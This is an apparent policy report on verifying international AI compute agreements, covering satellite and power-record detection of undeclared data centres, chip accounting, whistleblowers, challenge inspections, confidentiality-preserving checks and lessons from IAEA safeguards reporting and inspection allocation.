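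Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 MW are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Whether this is good enough depends on the rule's threshold. Missing a few sites with 1,000 H100s would be acceptable under a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, which such a site would take eight years to reach, but not under MIRI's threshold.

The smallest site that satellites can reveal also depends on chip efficiency, because satellites detect heat and compute rules are based on operations. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents would give off only as much heat as one with 10,000 does now. The smallest detectable site would then have twice the computing power, even if satellites and analysts were as good as before.

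*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others and may struggle to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Infrared images could show whether a site is in use, because a building full of constantly running chips may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. Inspectors would still have to check each site against the list of declared data centres and find out what the undeclared ones contain.

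### The evidence for 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10 MW figure from Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, published in 2025. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are consistent with a true detection rate of up to 60% for small sites. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. The program found every larger site, but this result is also hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. The true detection rate for larger sites could be as low as 83% if there were 20 of them, or 96% if there were 100.

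They do not report the false alarm rate either, which matters when searching a whole country. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of a million large buildings would give analysts 10,000 places to check.

The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis based on open sources, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Such a study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but it cannot establish the size of the smallest detectable site. Searchers might find smaller sites with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have capabilities that published research does not reflect. It is best to treat 10 MW as a rough planning figure for now.

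All of these results come from sites that nobody was trying to hide. Deliberate concealment would lower every detection rate for undeclared sites, but nobody has measured by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten say that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if a state is actively concealing them, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

An agreement could make concealment a violation in itself. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It found seven prohibitions on concealment and ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of surveillance. All 17 were in treaties between two parties. A US–Chinese agreement could therefore follow precedent, but a treaty with many members would have none in the database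 to follow.

### How much computing power open sources can locate

Epoch AI's public database of large AI data centres is the best available test of what a search can achieve without secret intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch had located sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but this combines figures from two dates. The 15% comes from Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in November 2025 compared 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites with a world total of about 15 million. The 15 million and 20.2 million totals both measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, not the number of physical chips. Epoch's coverage has since tripled.

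| Date | Share of world AI compute located | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 15% | 13 sites |
| 31 March 2026 | 26% | 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents |
| 16 September 2026 | 44% | 86 sites |
| 3 December 2026 | 46% | 96 sites in late November |

The March figure appears in *Largest AI Data Center*, the September figure in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the November site count in Epoch AI's *Data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79% for the December estimate. The interval is so wide that the small rise since September may not reflect a real increase.

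Epoch's researchers usually begin with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post, then search satellite images for the site. They look for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they identified the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio.

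They then estimate a site's power from the size and number of its cooling units. Where they could check an estimate against another source, it was between 77% and 118% of that source's figure. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

The 46% measures coverage and is not a detection rate, because Epoch has not tried to find every site. It prioritises the largest ones, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out any that opened before 2024. A government with more staff could probably find much more. But Epoch relies heavily on building permits, air-quality permits and company statements, which a state running a secret site would not publish. The figure could therefore understate what a well-funded search would find among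 ordinary sites and greatly overstate what it would find among hidden ones.

Epoch says that many sites below 100 MW may be missing from its database and could add up to a significant amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to begin failing at 10 MW, a tenth of that size, so finding undeclared sites also depends on knowing where to look. Epoch also notes that Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Such a building probably draws more than 10 MW, so the 10 MW figure does not hold for every ordinary design, although Epoch expects this design to become less viable as chips produce more heat.

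Evidence from outside the United States is thinner but growing. In November 2026 Epoch published an analysis of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, estimating its capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest known data centre by compute. That would put the Horinger site at about 78,000 H100-equivalents. Open sources can evidently reveal a Chinese site of that size, at least when its owner is a well-known company.

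### Chips without a known owner

Inspectors can also approach the problem from the other end, by working out how many chips are left over once they have accounted for the rest:

$$\text{largest hidden cluster} \leq \text{chips made} - \text{chips accounted for}$$

Epoch could assign 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to specific companies, which leaves 4.5 million. About 1.12 million of these belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

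A single cluster of a million H100-equivalents would be nearly as large as Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million and uses 946 MW. It would be about a hundred times the size at which satellites detect most sites. The satellite evidence makes the bound more informative. If searchers could rule out large hidden sites, a million missing H100-equivalents would have to be spread over at least a hundred sites of 10,000 or fewer, and each extra site would make discovery more likely.

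The bound is less solid than it looks because Epoch has not physically located most of the chips it assigns to an owner. Epoch estimates ownership from company accounts, analysts' reports and spending figures, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. For instance, Nvidia has said that its five largest cloud customers account for slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that share among them. This is a sensible way to study the industry, but a company can own a chip without outsiders knowing which building it is in.

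The method works best for firms least likely to be hiding anything from the public. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch's figures put Chinese chips in a single category, but inspectors enforcing a US–Chinese agreement would need them broken down by owner.

Errors in the accounts can also be as large as the bound. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch found in April 2026 that it had overstated the compute of its "Other" owners by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total, because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. Two weeks later it added an estimate of chips smuggled into mainland China. But in June Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* still stated that its Chinese figures excluded smuggled chips, so it is unclear which of Epoch's published totals include them.

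A compute rule would need much more precise accounts than estimates from sales revenue can provide. The 7,900 H100s that could reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in a year are only 0.04% of 20.2 million. For $10^{24}$ FLOP, 79 would be enough. A registry of serial numbers could be precise enough, but only for chips made after it began or found in the first round of declarations. Suppliers' records could help with older chips. Baker and colleagues note that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so inspectors could also look for deliveries of these to undeclared sites.

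### Electricity records

Utility records might reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above, because most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than by night, while a data centre's use is high and fairly constant. Wasil and colleagues point to economists who compared China's electricity consumption with its reported economic growth and suspected that the growth figures were exaggerated. Inspectors could compare a region's consumption with what its declared users should need.

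A utility can see a constant load of 10 MW, but this does not prove that there is a data centre. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency miners have similar loads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A 100 kW load is indistinguishable from those of millions of businesses. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a state could refuse.

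Koopmanschap and Barten describe power records and satellite images as independent, so that using both narrows the list of suspected sites more than using either alone. If the two searches were independent, inspectors could also estimate how many sites both had missed, using the method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose satellite images reveal 80 undeclared sites, power records reveal 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The satellite search found 48 of the 60 sites in the power records, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all undeclared sites, the total is 100. The two searches together found 92, so both missed eight.

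Inspectors could search for hidden sites by cooling equipment and by electricity use, then estimate how many they had missed from the overlap between the two lists. This would be the nearest thing to a measured detection rate for hidden sites, but it assumes that the two searches miss sites independently, which is doubtful. A small data centre has less cooling equipment and uses less electricity, so it is likely to escape both searches, and a state hiding a site would presumably try to defeat both. The lists would then overlap more than independent searches would, and inspectors would underestimate the number of sites they had missed. The estimate is therefore most useful as a minimum, and it would be more credible if one list came from a very different source, such as people.

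### People who know

Building and running a data centre involves researchers, technicians, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal a secret one. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to be especially valuable to international inspectors, who would otherwise lack access to inside information. They also argue that states would probably sign an agreement on AI computing power only if concern about AI were widespread, which would make whistleblowers more likely. The public may well be concerned, but a government could choose the staff of a secret project for their loyalty.

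If each of $m$ people independently has a probability $q$ of reporting the site, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

If $q$ is 1%, a site known to 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure, and one known to 20 has an 18% chance. The 1% is only an illustration, and the decisions would hardly be independent, since everyone at a site faces the same threats and rewards. But the formula shows why this method, too, works less well on smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

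Governments can try to raise $q$. Wasil and colleagues describe the programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million after the company settled for $415 million. The programme depends on American courts and legal protection, which an employee of a secret state laboratory would not have. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews in person, so that staff do not have to find a safe way to contact inspectors. Inspectors could interview only people they knew about, such as employees of declared sites who might have heard of undeclared ones.

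### Why challenge inspections may go unused

Satellite images, power records and informants can only raise suspicions, and somebody has to enter the building to confirm them. In a challenge inspection, one party to an agreement asks inspectors to visit a site that another party has not declared. Baker and colleagues include inspections of suspect sites among their proposed checks, and think satellite images and open sources would be especially useful alongside these inspections.

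States that have the right to demand an inspection may not use it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. They name no cases, so it is hard to judge how strong the pattern is, but the incentives make it plausible. A government that demands an inspection publicly accuses another government. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, and it may have revealed how it gathers intelligence.

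Suppose a correct accusation is worth $B$ to the accuser and a mistaken one costs it $C$. It gains from asking only if its confidence that the site is real exceeds

$$\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If $B$ and $C$ are equal, the accuser needs to be more than 50% sure. If a powerful ally will protect the violator from any penalty, a correct accusation achieves less, so $B$ is lower. If $B$ falls to a quarter of $C$, the accuser needs to be more than 80% sure. A few cooling units and a flat electricity bill would rarely make an accuser that sure. In an agreement between the United States and China, the accused would itself be a great power and could resist penalties without an ally's help.

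Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that certain anomalies in the monitoring data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another by requesting one. Choosing the trigger is difficult, and they leave it to future work. If every unexplained load of 10 MW led to an inspection, inspectors would spend much of their time at smelters and cryptocurrency mines. A stricter trigger would miss more hidden sites. A suspected state could still refuse entry, but the refusal would itself be a breach.

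For the largest sites, the parties could let inspectors visit every data centre that anyone can find, without requiring a trigger. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it omits many Chinese sites. An existing inspectorate already works at this scale: the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kW. At 3,000 visits a year, inspectors would need three to ten years to see each of them once, far longer than a site with 100 H100s would need to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP.

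## What inspections reveal and what the public can see

An inspector who visits a data centre to check how much computing a training run used may also learn how the developer trains its models. Governments and companies fear this kind of transparency when they negotiate inspections. Another kind is how much inspectors disclose about how well their own checks work. The two don't always go together. For example, IAEA inspectors see a great deal inside nuclear plants, but the agency publishes little about how often it meets its own goals.

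### What an inspection could expose

Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on verifying AI limits, Daley (2026) adds several state secrets to the list. The table shows the main risks to confidentiality and the checks that could create each one.

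| What could leak | Checks that might expose it | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Re-running training from saved copies | The finished model, without the cost of training it |
| Code and training methods | Re-running, recording data between chips | A developer's most valuable know-how |
| Training data | Re-running | Material for a similar model, or private records |
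| Customers and their requests | Recording traffic into and out of the site | Business secrets and personal information |
| Military and intelligence work | Activity logs, network traffic, visits | Knowledge of which sites support national security |
| Weak points | Visits, chip inventories, records of outages | Targets for sabotage, or an estimate of how fast a state could mobilise its chips |

Weights are the most serious risk because, unlike a nuclear enrichment plant, they are small enough for an inspector to carry out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

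*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes that, if researchers develop secure ways to inspect chips, the remaining secrecy concerns would be no worse than those that states accepted in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The comparison is convincing for the locations of data centres, many of which are already public. It is less convincing for model weights, because a rival that obtained them would have the model itself, whereas learning the location of a missile base did not give a rival the missiles.

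The IAEA protects secrets mainly by controlling what happens to information after inspectors collect it. Its Board approved a confidentiality regime in 1997. According to the IAEA, safeguards staff can see information only if their duties require it, they work on a network separate from the rest of the agency, and they sign a confidentiality undertaking that binds them even after they leave. But the inspected state has to trust the agency to follow these rules. Daley considers such trust inadequate for AI and proposes a standard he calls filterability. Under this standard, monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed.

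### Four ways to limit what inspectors learn

**Managed access** lets inspectors into a site while the inspected party controls where they go and what they see. A data centre operator might cover screens, lock certain rooms or let inspectors read serial numbers but not connect to the servers. Inspectors can sometimes do their job without going inside. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors checked an American factory's output in Utah.

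Inspectors miss any evidence in rooms they cannot enter, and even a partial view of the right object may not show whether it is permitted. The Soviet Union's banned SS-20 missile and its permitted SS-25 had identical first stages, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, so an inspector who saw only that stage could not tell which missile it belonged to. In a data centre, how much a closed room matters depends on the compute threshold. A group of 500 H100s kept from inspectors could complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 58 days, but would need almost 16 years for $10^{26}$ FLOP.

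**Equipment that both sides trust** can collect evidence without showing inspectors the contents. The gateway proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The operator keeps the original data, and inspectors receive only the hashes, through an optical fibre. A passive splitter on the fibre gives the operator an identical copy of the signal, so the operator can recompute the hashes and would notice if the line carried anything else. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching originals into a secure cluster that checks them without displaying them. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 of these random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record.

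The splitter reduces the need to trust any chip. The paper cites a 2026 survey that found no single technique can show convincingly that a highly capable adversary has not tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. But with the splitter, inspectors cannot see the computation directly. The gateway makes it harder to smuggle out the results of a forbidden job, but it does not stop the job itself or rule out hidden messages in users' requests. Guards must still check that no other cable or transmitter connects the cluster to the outside.

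**Pass-or-fail outputs** limit what leaves the secure cluster. Inspectors might learn only whether a sampled job complied. One answer reveals very little, but several can be combined. If inspectors could repeatedly ask whether a run was larger than a figure of their choice, ten answers would narrow its size to one of 1,024 ranges. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) discusses a similar problem in commercial services. OpenAI's automated safety review, for example, discloses only predefined signals about a user's activity. The paper warns that such outputs still carry information derived from the user and may reveal more than intended.

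A "fail" result also doesn't show why the check failed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that a mismatch could come from cheating, a faulty evaluation program or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. If one honest record in 10,000 fails by accident, an audit with 3,200 challenges will produce at least one failure 27% of the time. The paper therefore recommends that the parties agree on a procedure for disclosing more information in stages until they can tell whether error or malice caused the failure. So an honest operator might have to give up some secrecy after an accidental failure, when the other side has begun to suspect it.

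**Zero-knowledge proofs** are cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator might prove that the training run matching a certain hash used less than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and inspectors would learn only that. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes an AI system that analyses a secret molecule for a drug company, whose prospective partner wants to check the conclusion without seeing the molecule's structure. Ideally, checking the proof would also take much less work than repeating the analysis. But the paper cites known limits on such short checks for computations that consult an outside source, even when privacy isn't required.

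Ansari reports Shavit's view that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for large training runs, and the low-trust system overview treats them as a later option if they mature. Even an efficient proof would cover only the claim the parties had agreed to test, using records the operator supplied, so it would provide no evidence about an unrecorded run. Inspectors would also see no raw data, so they could not spot suspicious activity that nobody had thought to ask about.

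### Can better detection make agreement harder?

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement. He cites the test-ban talks of early 1963 as a precedent. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect on site. It asked for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, but the number mattered because every inspection offered both assurance and an opportunity to spy. Both figures reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than seismologists' calculations.

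Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. Better analysis helps each side find undeclared runs, but it also helps them learn other things from the same data. Regular compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. Better AI systems might be able to infer still more from the data in future. A government that fears this will restrict what it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then use the uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying.

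Whether this happens depends on where the improvement in detection comes from. Suppose that in 1963 better analysis of inspection data had let Washington settle for five visits, but had also made each visit so revealing that Moscow would allow only one. The gap would still have been four. If seismometers outside the Soviet Union had improved instead, Washington might have settled for three visits, and Moscow would have had little reason to lower its offer. Better remote detection can therefore help an agreement, while extracting more information from the same access may harm it. Daley grants that remote sensors can reduce intrusion, but he expects the same analytical systems to be used for both purposes.

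Harack (2026) takes the opposite view in *AI Verification*, arguing that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. The hash gateway is a good test of this claim. It would break Daley's cycle for the contents, because hashes would reveal almost nothing about a model, even to a much better analytical system. But inspectors would still know when hashes arrived and roughly how many, which might show when a site was busy. A rival could combine that information with satellite images and job advertisements, and no treaty device can control what an intelligence agency infers from other sources.

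The low-trust system overview proposes a design meant to provide both secrecy and very detailed evidence. According to the overview, coarse figures such as a model's total training FLOP are probably not enough to catch a determined cheat, so it calls for evidence that uniquely identifies every piece of AI work. The confidential data would never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. The other side would install sensors to watch for radio or acoustic signals, but these could send out only an alarm. This would reveal far less than an ordinary inspection. But the operator would have to keep detailed records of its most sensitive work for as long as the agreement required, and trust that the protections would hold.

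Even with simpler tools, inspectors need more access to gain more assurance. A power meter reveals little about an operator's secrets, but Kimpson and colleagues found that it limits hidden work much more tightly if inspectors can also re-run declared jobs.

Daley's argument is a fair description of current methods, and the new designs are promising but unproven answers to it. The gateway is a schematic, and the system overview is a working draft open to correction by experts. Daley mentions recent work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole regime could withstand a hostile state. The gateway would be cheap to test, since its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

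Such tests would not settle how much risk is acceptable. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but whether it was practical depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and both sides could choose the assumptions that suited them. Daley wants joint technical tests to begin before negotiating positions become fixed. The scientists who did this for the test-ban treaty took two decades, which he considers far too slow for AI. The inspectors at the missile factories give some reason for optimism because they show that rivals can accept intrusive checks when both want the agreement.

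### What the IAEA discloses about its own performance

The IAEA reports on its safeguards work in two documents. The Safeguards Implementation Report goes to member states and is not public. The IAEA's Board discussed the report for 2025 in June 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. The agency publishes a shorter Safeguards Statement with its overall conclusions.

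The IAEA's published statement for 2025 covers 190 states, according to a July 2026 report by Elbalad News, an Egyptian outlet. The agency drew a conclusion for 179 of them, including 75 for which it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. It drew none for the other 11, which still had an old version of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA had already said in 2025 that it was "no longer able to draw a safeguards conclusion" for such states because this version limits its work.

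The agency also publishes figures on its activities. In 2025 inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 checks in the field and examined over 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency had almost 1,400 cameras in place and bought over 2,800 satellite images. These figures measure how much work the agency did, but not how likely inspectors were to notice a diversion.

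The restricted report used to be more informative. FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017) compares three editions and finds that information on inspection goals gradually disappeared, while financial information increased.

| Edition | What it disclosed about inspection goals | Results for enrichment plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Separate results for quantity and timeliness, by type of facility, with reasons for failures | Quantity goal fully met at 6 of 9 plants, timeliness goal at 8 of 9 |
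| 2010 | One combined result for each type of facility | In states without an Additional Protocol, objectives met at 6 of 8 plants evaluated |
| 2015 | None | None |

The 2000 edition also reported that inspectors had fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with plutonium, highly enriched uranium or spent fuel, and the timeliness goal at 85%. It analysed each failure without naming the facility or country. A missed goal showed governments where the agency's assurance was weaker, but it was not evidence of diversion.

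Without these results, a government reading the report for 2015 could see that inspectors had done more work but not whether they had met their goals more often. In 2010, inspectors made 73 inspections of enrichment plants in states without an Additional Protocol and spent 433 person-days on them. In 2015, they made 249 inspections and spent 1,707 person-days, nearly four times as many.

FDD attributes some of the change to the IAEA's move away from uniform criteria. If inspectors no longer follow the same plan everywhere, a worldwide percentage means less than it did in 2000. But FDD notes that the IAEA's guidelines still set minimum quantity and timeliness goals for facilities and states, so the agency could have continued to report on them. The IAEA had also told its Board in 2014 that performance results would continue to appear in the annual report. FDD's comparison ends with the 2015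 edition, and later editions may have been more informative.

### Should a compute inspectorate publish its results?

Member states pay for inspections and rely on the conclusions, so they have good reason to ask whether inspectors met their goals. Publishing the results would also let independent researchers find weaknesses and could encourage governments to fix them. The IAEA, for example, has been open about the states for which it can draw no conclusion, and four of them changed their small quantities protocols in 2025, though publicity may not have been the reason.

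Outsiders can learn something from a treaty's terms alone. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, scores 31 arms control agreements on six variables, including how much access inspectors have, how independent they are and whether inspections happen automatically. Outsiders could score a compute agreement the same way on the day it was signed, but the score would measure the regime's design, not its results.

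The main argument against publishing results, that a violator could use them to find thin coverage, is weak for declared sites. The operator already knows how often inspectors came and which cameras were broken, and a percentage published a year later for a large group of sites would tell the operator very little more. Publishing figures for small groups is riskier. The IAEA's 2000 report covered only four plants for reprocessing spent fuel, so readers could probably have guessed where a failure had occurred.

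The objection is much stronger for undeclared sites. If inspectors announced that their searches rarely found data centres below a certain size, a violator would build below that size. Publishing the probability of detection could deter violations if it were high, but encourage them if it were low. But if an agency published only good results, withholding a figure would reveal that it was bad. The parties should therefore decide before inspections begin which figures to publish every year, regardless of the results.

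### A proposed division of compute metrics

The table's division of compute metrics by who should see them is this report's own synthesis; no published proposal sorts them this way. It builds on Daley's suggestion that a trusted panel keep the methods of sensitive tests secret but release their conclusions and ranges of uncertainty.

| Who sees it | Metric | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Target detection probabilities, timeliness goals and the significant quantity | Outsiders cannot judge results without knowing the targets |
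| Public | Share of declared sites where inspectors met each goal, for groups of at least ten sites and after a delay | Shows performance without pointing to a site |
| Public | False alarm rates from tests | Shows how much weight an alarm deserves |
| Public | The conclusion for each state, including "no conclusion" | Prevents silence from passing as approval |
| Parties | Declared sites, with the capacity and chip count of each | Other governments can compare them with their own intelligence, but a public list would help saboteurs and thieves |
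| Parties | Missed goals and unresolved anomalies at each site | Governments may need to act, while a public accusation could be premature |
| Confidential to the inspectorate | Sites and chips selected for future checks | Advance notice would defeat random selection |
| Confidential to the inspectorate | Unrepaired weaknesses in instruments, and the identities of informants | Disclosure would help violators or endanger people |
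| Confidential to the operator | Weights, code, training data and customers' requests | Inspectors need only the result of the check |

Governments need to know the size of the smallest hidden site that a search can reliably find to judge whether a compute threshold is enforceable. But in an agreement between two rivals, each government is also a potential violator. A violator who knew the limit was 10 MW could build a 5 MW site with about 5,000 H100s and complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in six days. A jointly trusted panel could keep the exact figure secret and tell governments only whether it was small enough to enforce the agreed threshold. For now, secrecy would achieve little because the estimate of 10 MW is already public. It would become more useful if inspectors learned to find smaller sites than published research suggests they can.

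## Dividing inspection effort efficiently and fairly

Inspectors cannot check every chip, so they have to choose which countries to focus on. If they visit every country equally often, no government can complain of being singled out, but they will spend much of their time where the risk is low. If they concentrate on the places where a violation seems most likely, they will probably catch more violations for the same money, but the governments they visit most will ask why they are under suspicion. IAEA member states argued over this choice between 2012 and 2014.

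### What the IAEA has to divide

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 checks at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2025, Elbalad News reported. Of the 190 states it covered, 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 138 of those also had an Additional Protocol. Inspectors collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua. For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 locations, so the number of checks did not rise with the number of places to inspect.

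The agency's inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or a little under five days per verification. That is about 50 days for each of the 280 inspectors the agency had in 2021. The regular safeguards budget was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, about the price of 5,000 to 6,000 advanced AI chips. A chip inspectorate of the same size would therefore cost very little compared with the industry it inspected, although governments might still be reluctant to pay for it.

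Governments are already reluctant to pay for the nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that Massimo Aparo, the agency's head of safeguards, considers its operating environment more "financially strained" than ever. Its workload has long been growing. In the five years to 2014, the IAEA placed 14% more nuclear material and 136 more facilities and other locations under safeguards.

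The IAEA has saved the most effort through integrated safeguards, which Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) describes as an optimised combination of all the measures available under a state's agreement and protocol. Inspectors can do fewer routine checks under integrated safeguards, but these apply only in states that have the broader conclusion, so two states with similar reactors can receive quite different numbers of inspections. The number of states under integrated safeguards rose from 53 in 2014 to 71 in 2024, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency.

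### The dispute over the state-level concept

In 2004, the IAEA gave the name "state-level concept" to planning safeguards for a country as a whole. According to Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, a 2020 study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, nobody seriously challenged the concept for eight years. Some governments began to question it at a meeting of the agency's Board in June 2012. Russia accused the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, of deciding on safeguards approaches "behind closed doors" and of carrying out member states' resolutions selectively.

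Mayhew attributes the timing to several events. In 2011 the Board found Syria in breach of its obligations, largely on the basis of American intelligence, which made some governments uneasy about where the agency got its information. The agency had also been using the phrase "information-driven safeguards", which sounded as though foreign spies would decide whom to inspect. It dropped the phrase after 2011. A 2010 speech by the head of safeguards had made the concept sound new, and the annual report the Board discussed in June 2012 described working methods that many diplomats did not recognise.

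The critics feared above all that political judgements would affect the agency's conclusions about particular states. Some suspected a "back door" that would let inspectors use Additional Protocol powers in states that had never accepted the protocol. Others complained that the Secretariat had consulted only some governments, or that only states under integrated safeguards had received tailored plans.

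As the last complaint shows, tailored plans generally let the agency inspect states less, so the inequality was not the one most critics feared. The 53 states with such plans were those the agency had the fewest doubts about. A state without an Additional Protocol could fairly say it got more routine inspections than its neighbour, but the neighbour had given inspectors more information and wider access in return. The critics had a better case about the future, because the Secretariat intended to write such plans for every state, including those it had doubts about.

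The Secretariat first tried to explain the state-level concept in a report in August 2013. Mayhew calls the reaction "vitriolic". According to people at the Board meeting, one senior official said that the concept differed from integrated safeguards while another said they were the same. The member states demanded a second document. This time the Secretariat asked every government for its questions, held six technical meetings between January and July 2014, and published a much longer answer that August.

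In that answer, the IAEA promised "uniform processes" for all states with the same type of safeguards agreement. The concept would create no new rights or duties, and inspectors would use the measures in the Additional Protocol only where a state had one in force. Counting and measuring nuclear material would remain central, and inspectors would focus mainly on the most sensitive stages of the fuel cycle, which depend on a country's technology rather than its foreign policy.

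Some of the harshest critics received the document well. Mayhew thinks the consultations changed the course of the debate, although he wrote in 2020 that the concept was still disputed. He attributes part of the trouble to the small size of many diplomatic missions in Vienna, where one person may cover many issues and not have time to digest a long technical report. Small states would have the same difficulty with a compute agreement, whose technical documents would be at least as hard to read.

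The Secretariat's answer promises equal procedures, not equal numbers of inspections. It allows the agency to take six factors into account when it plans its work in a state:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn;
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities;
- the technical capabilities of the authority that accounts for its nuclear material;
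- the agency's ability to carry out particular measures there;
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation;
- the agency's experience of working in the state.

An outsider could check most of the first two from public information. The last two depend more on judgement, since a delayed visa may be a bureaucratic accident or an attempt to obstruct inspectors. The agency has tried to limit this discretion with standard tools, including a common technical description of every process that could lead to a bomb. But the resulting plans are internal documents, so a government that suspects unfair treatment cannot compare its plan with its neighbour's. A compute inspectorate could avoid much of the argument about unfair treatment by publishing the formula it uses to divide its effort and keeping only the individual selections secret.

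### States that choose what to offer

The promise of equal treatment applies only among states with the same type of agreement. Under the five nuclear powers' voluntary offer agreements, each government decides which facilities to offer before the agency selects any for inspection. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards at ten facilities across the five countries, according to JAEA, out of more than 1,300 locations worldwide. Its conclusion for these countries covers only the material at those facilities, which the state may withdraw, as Elbalad News reported.

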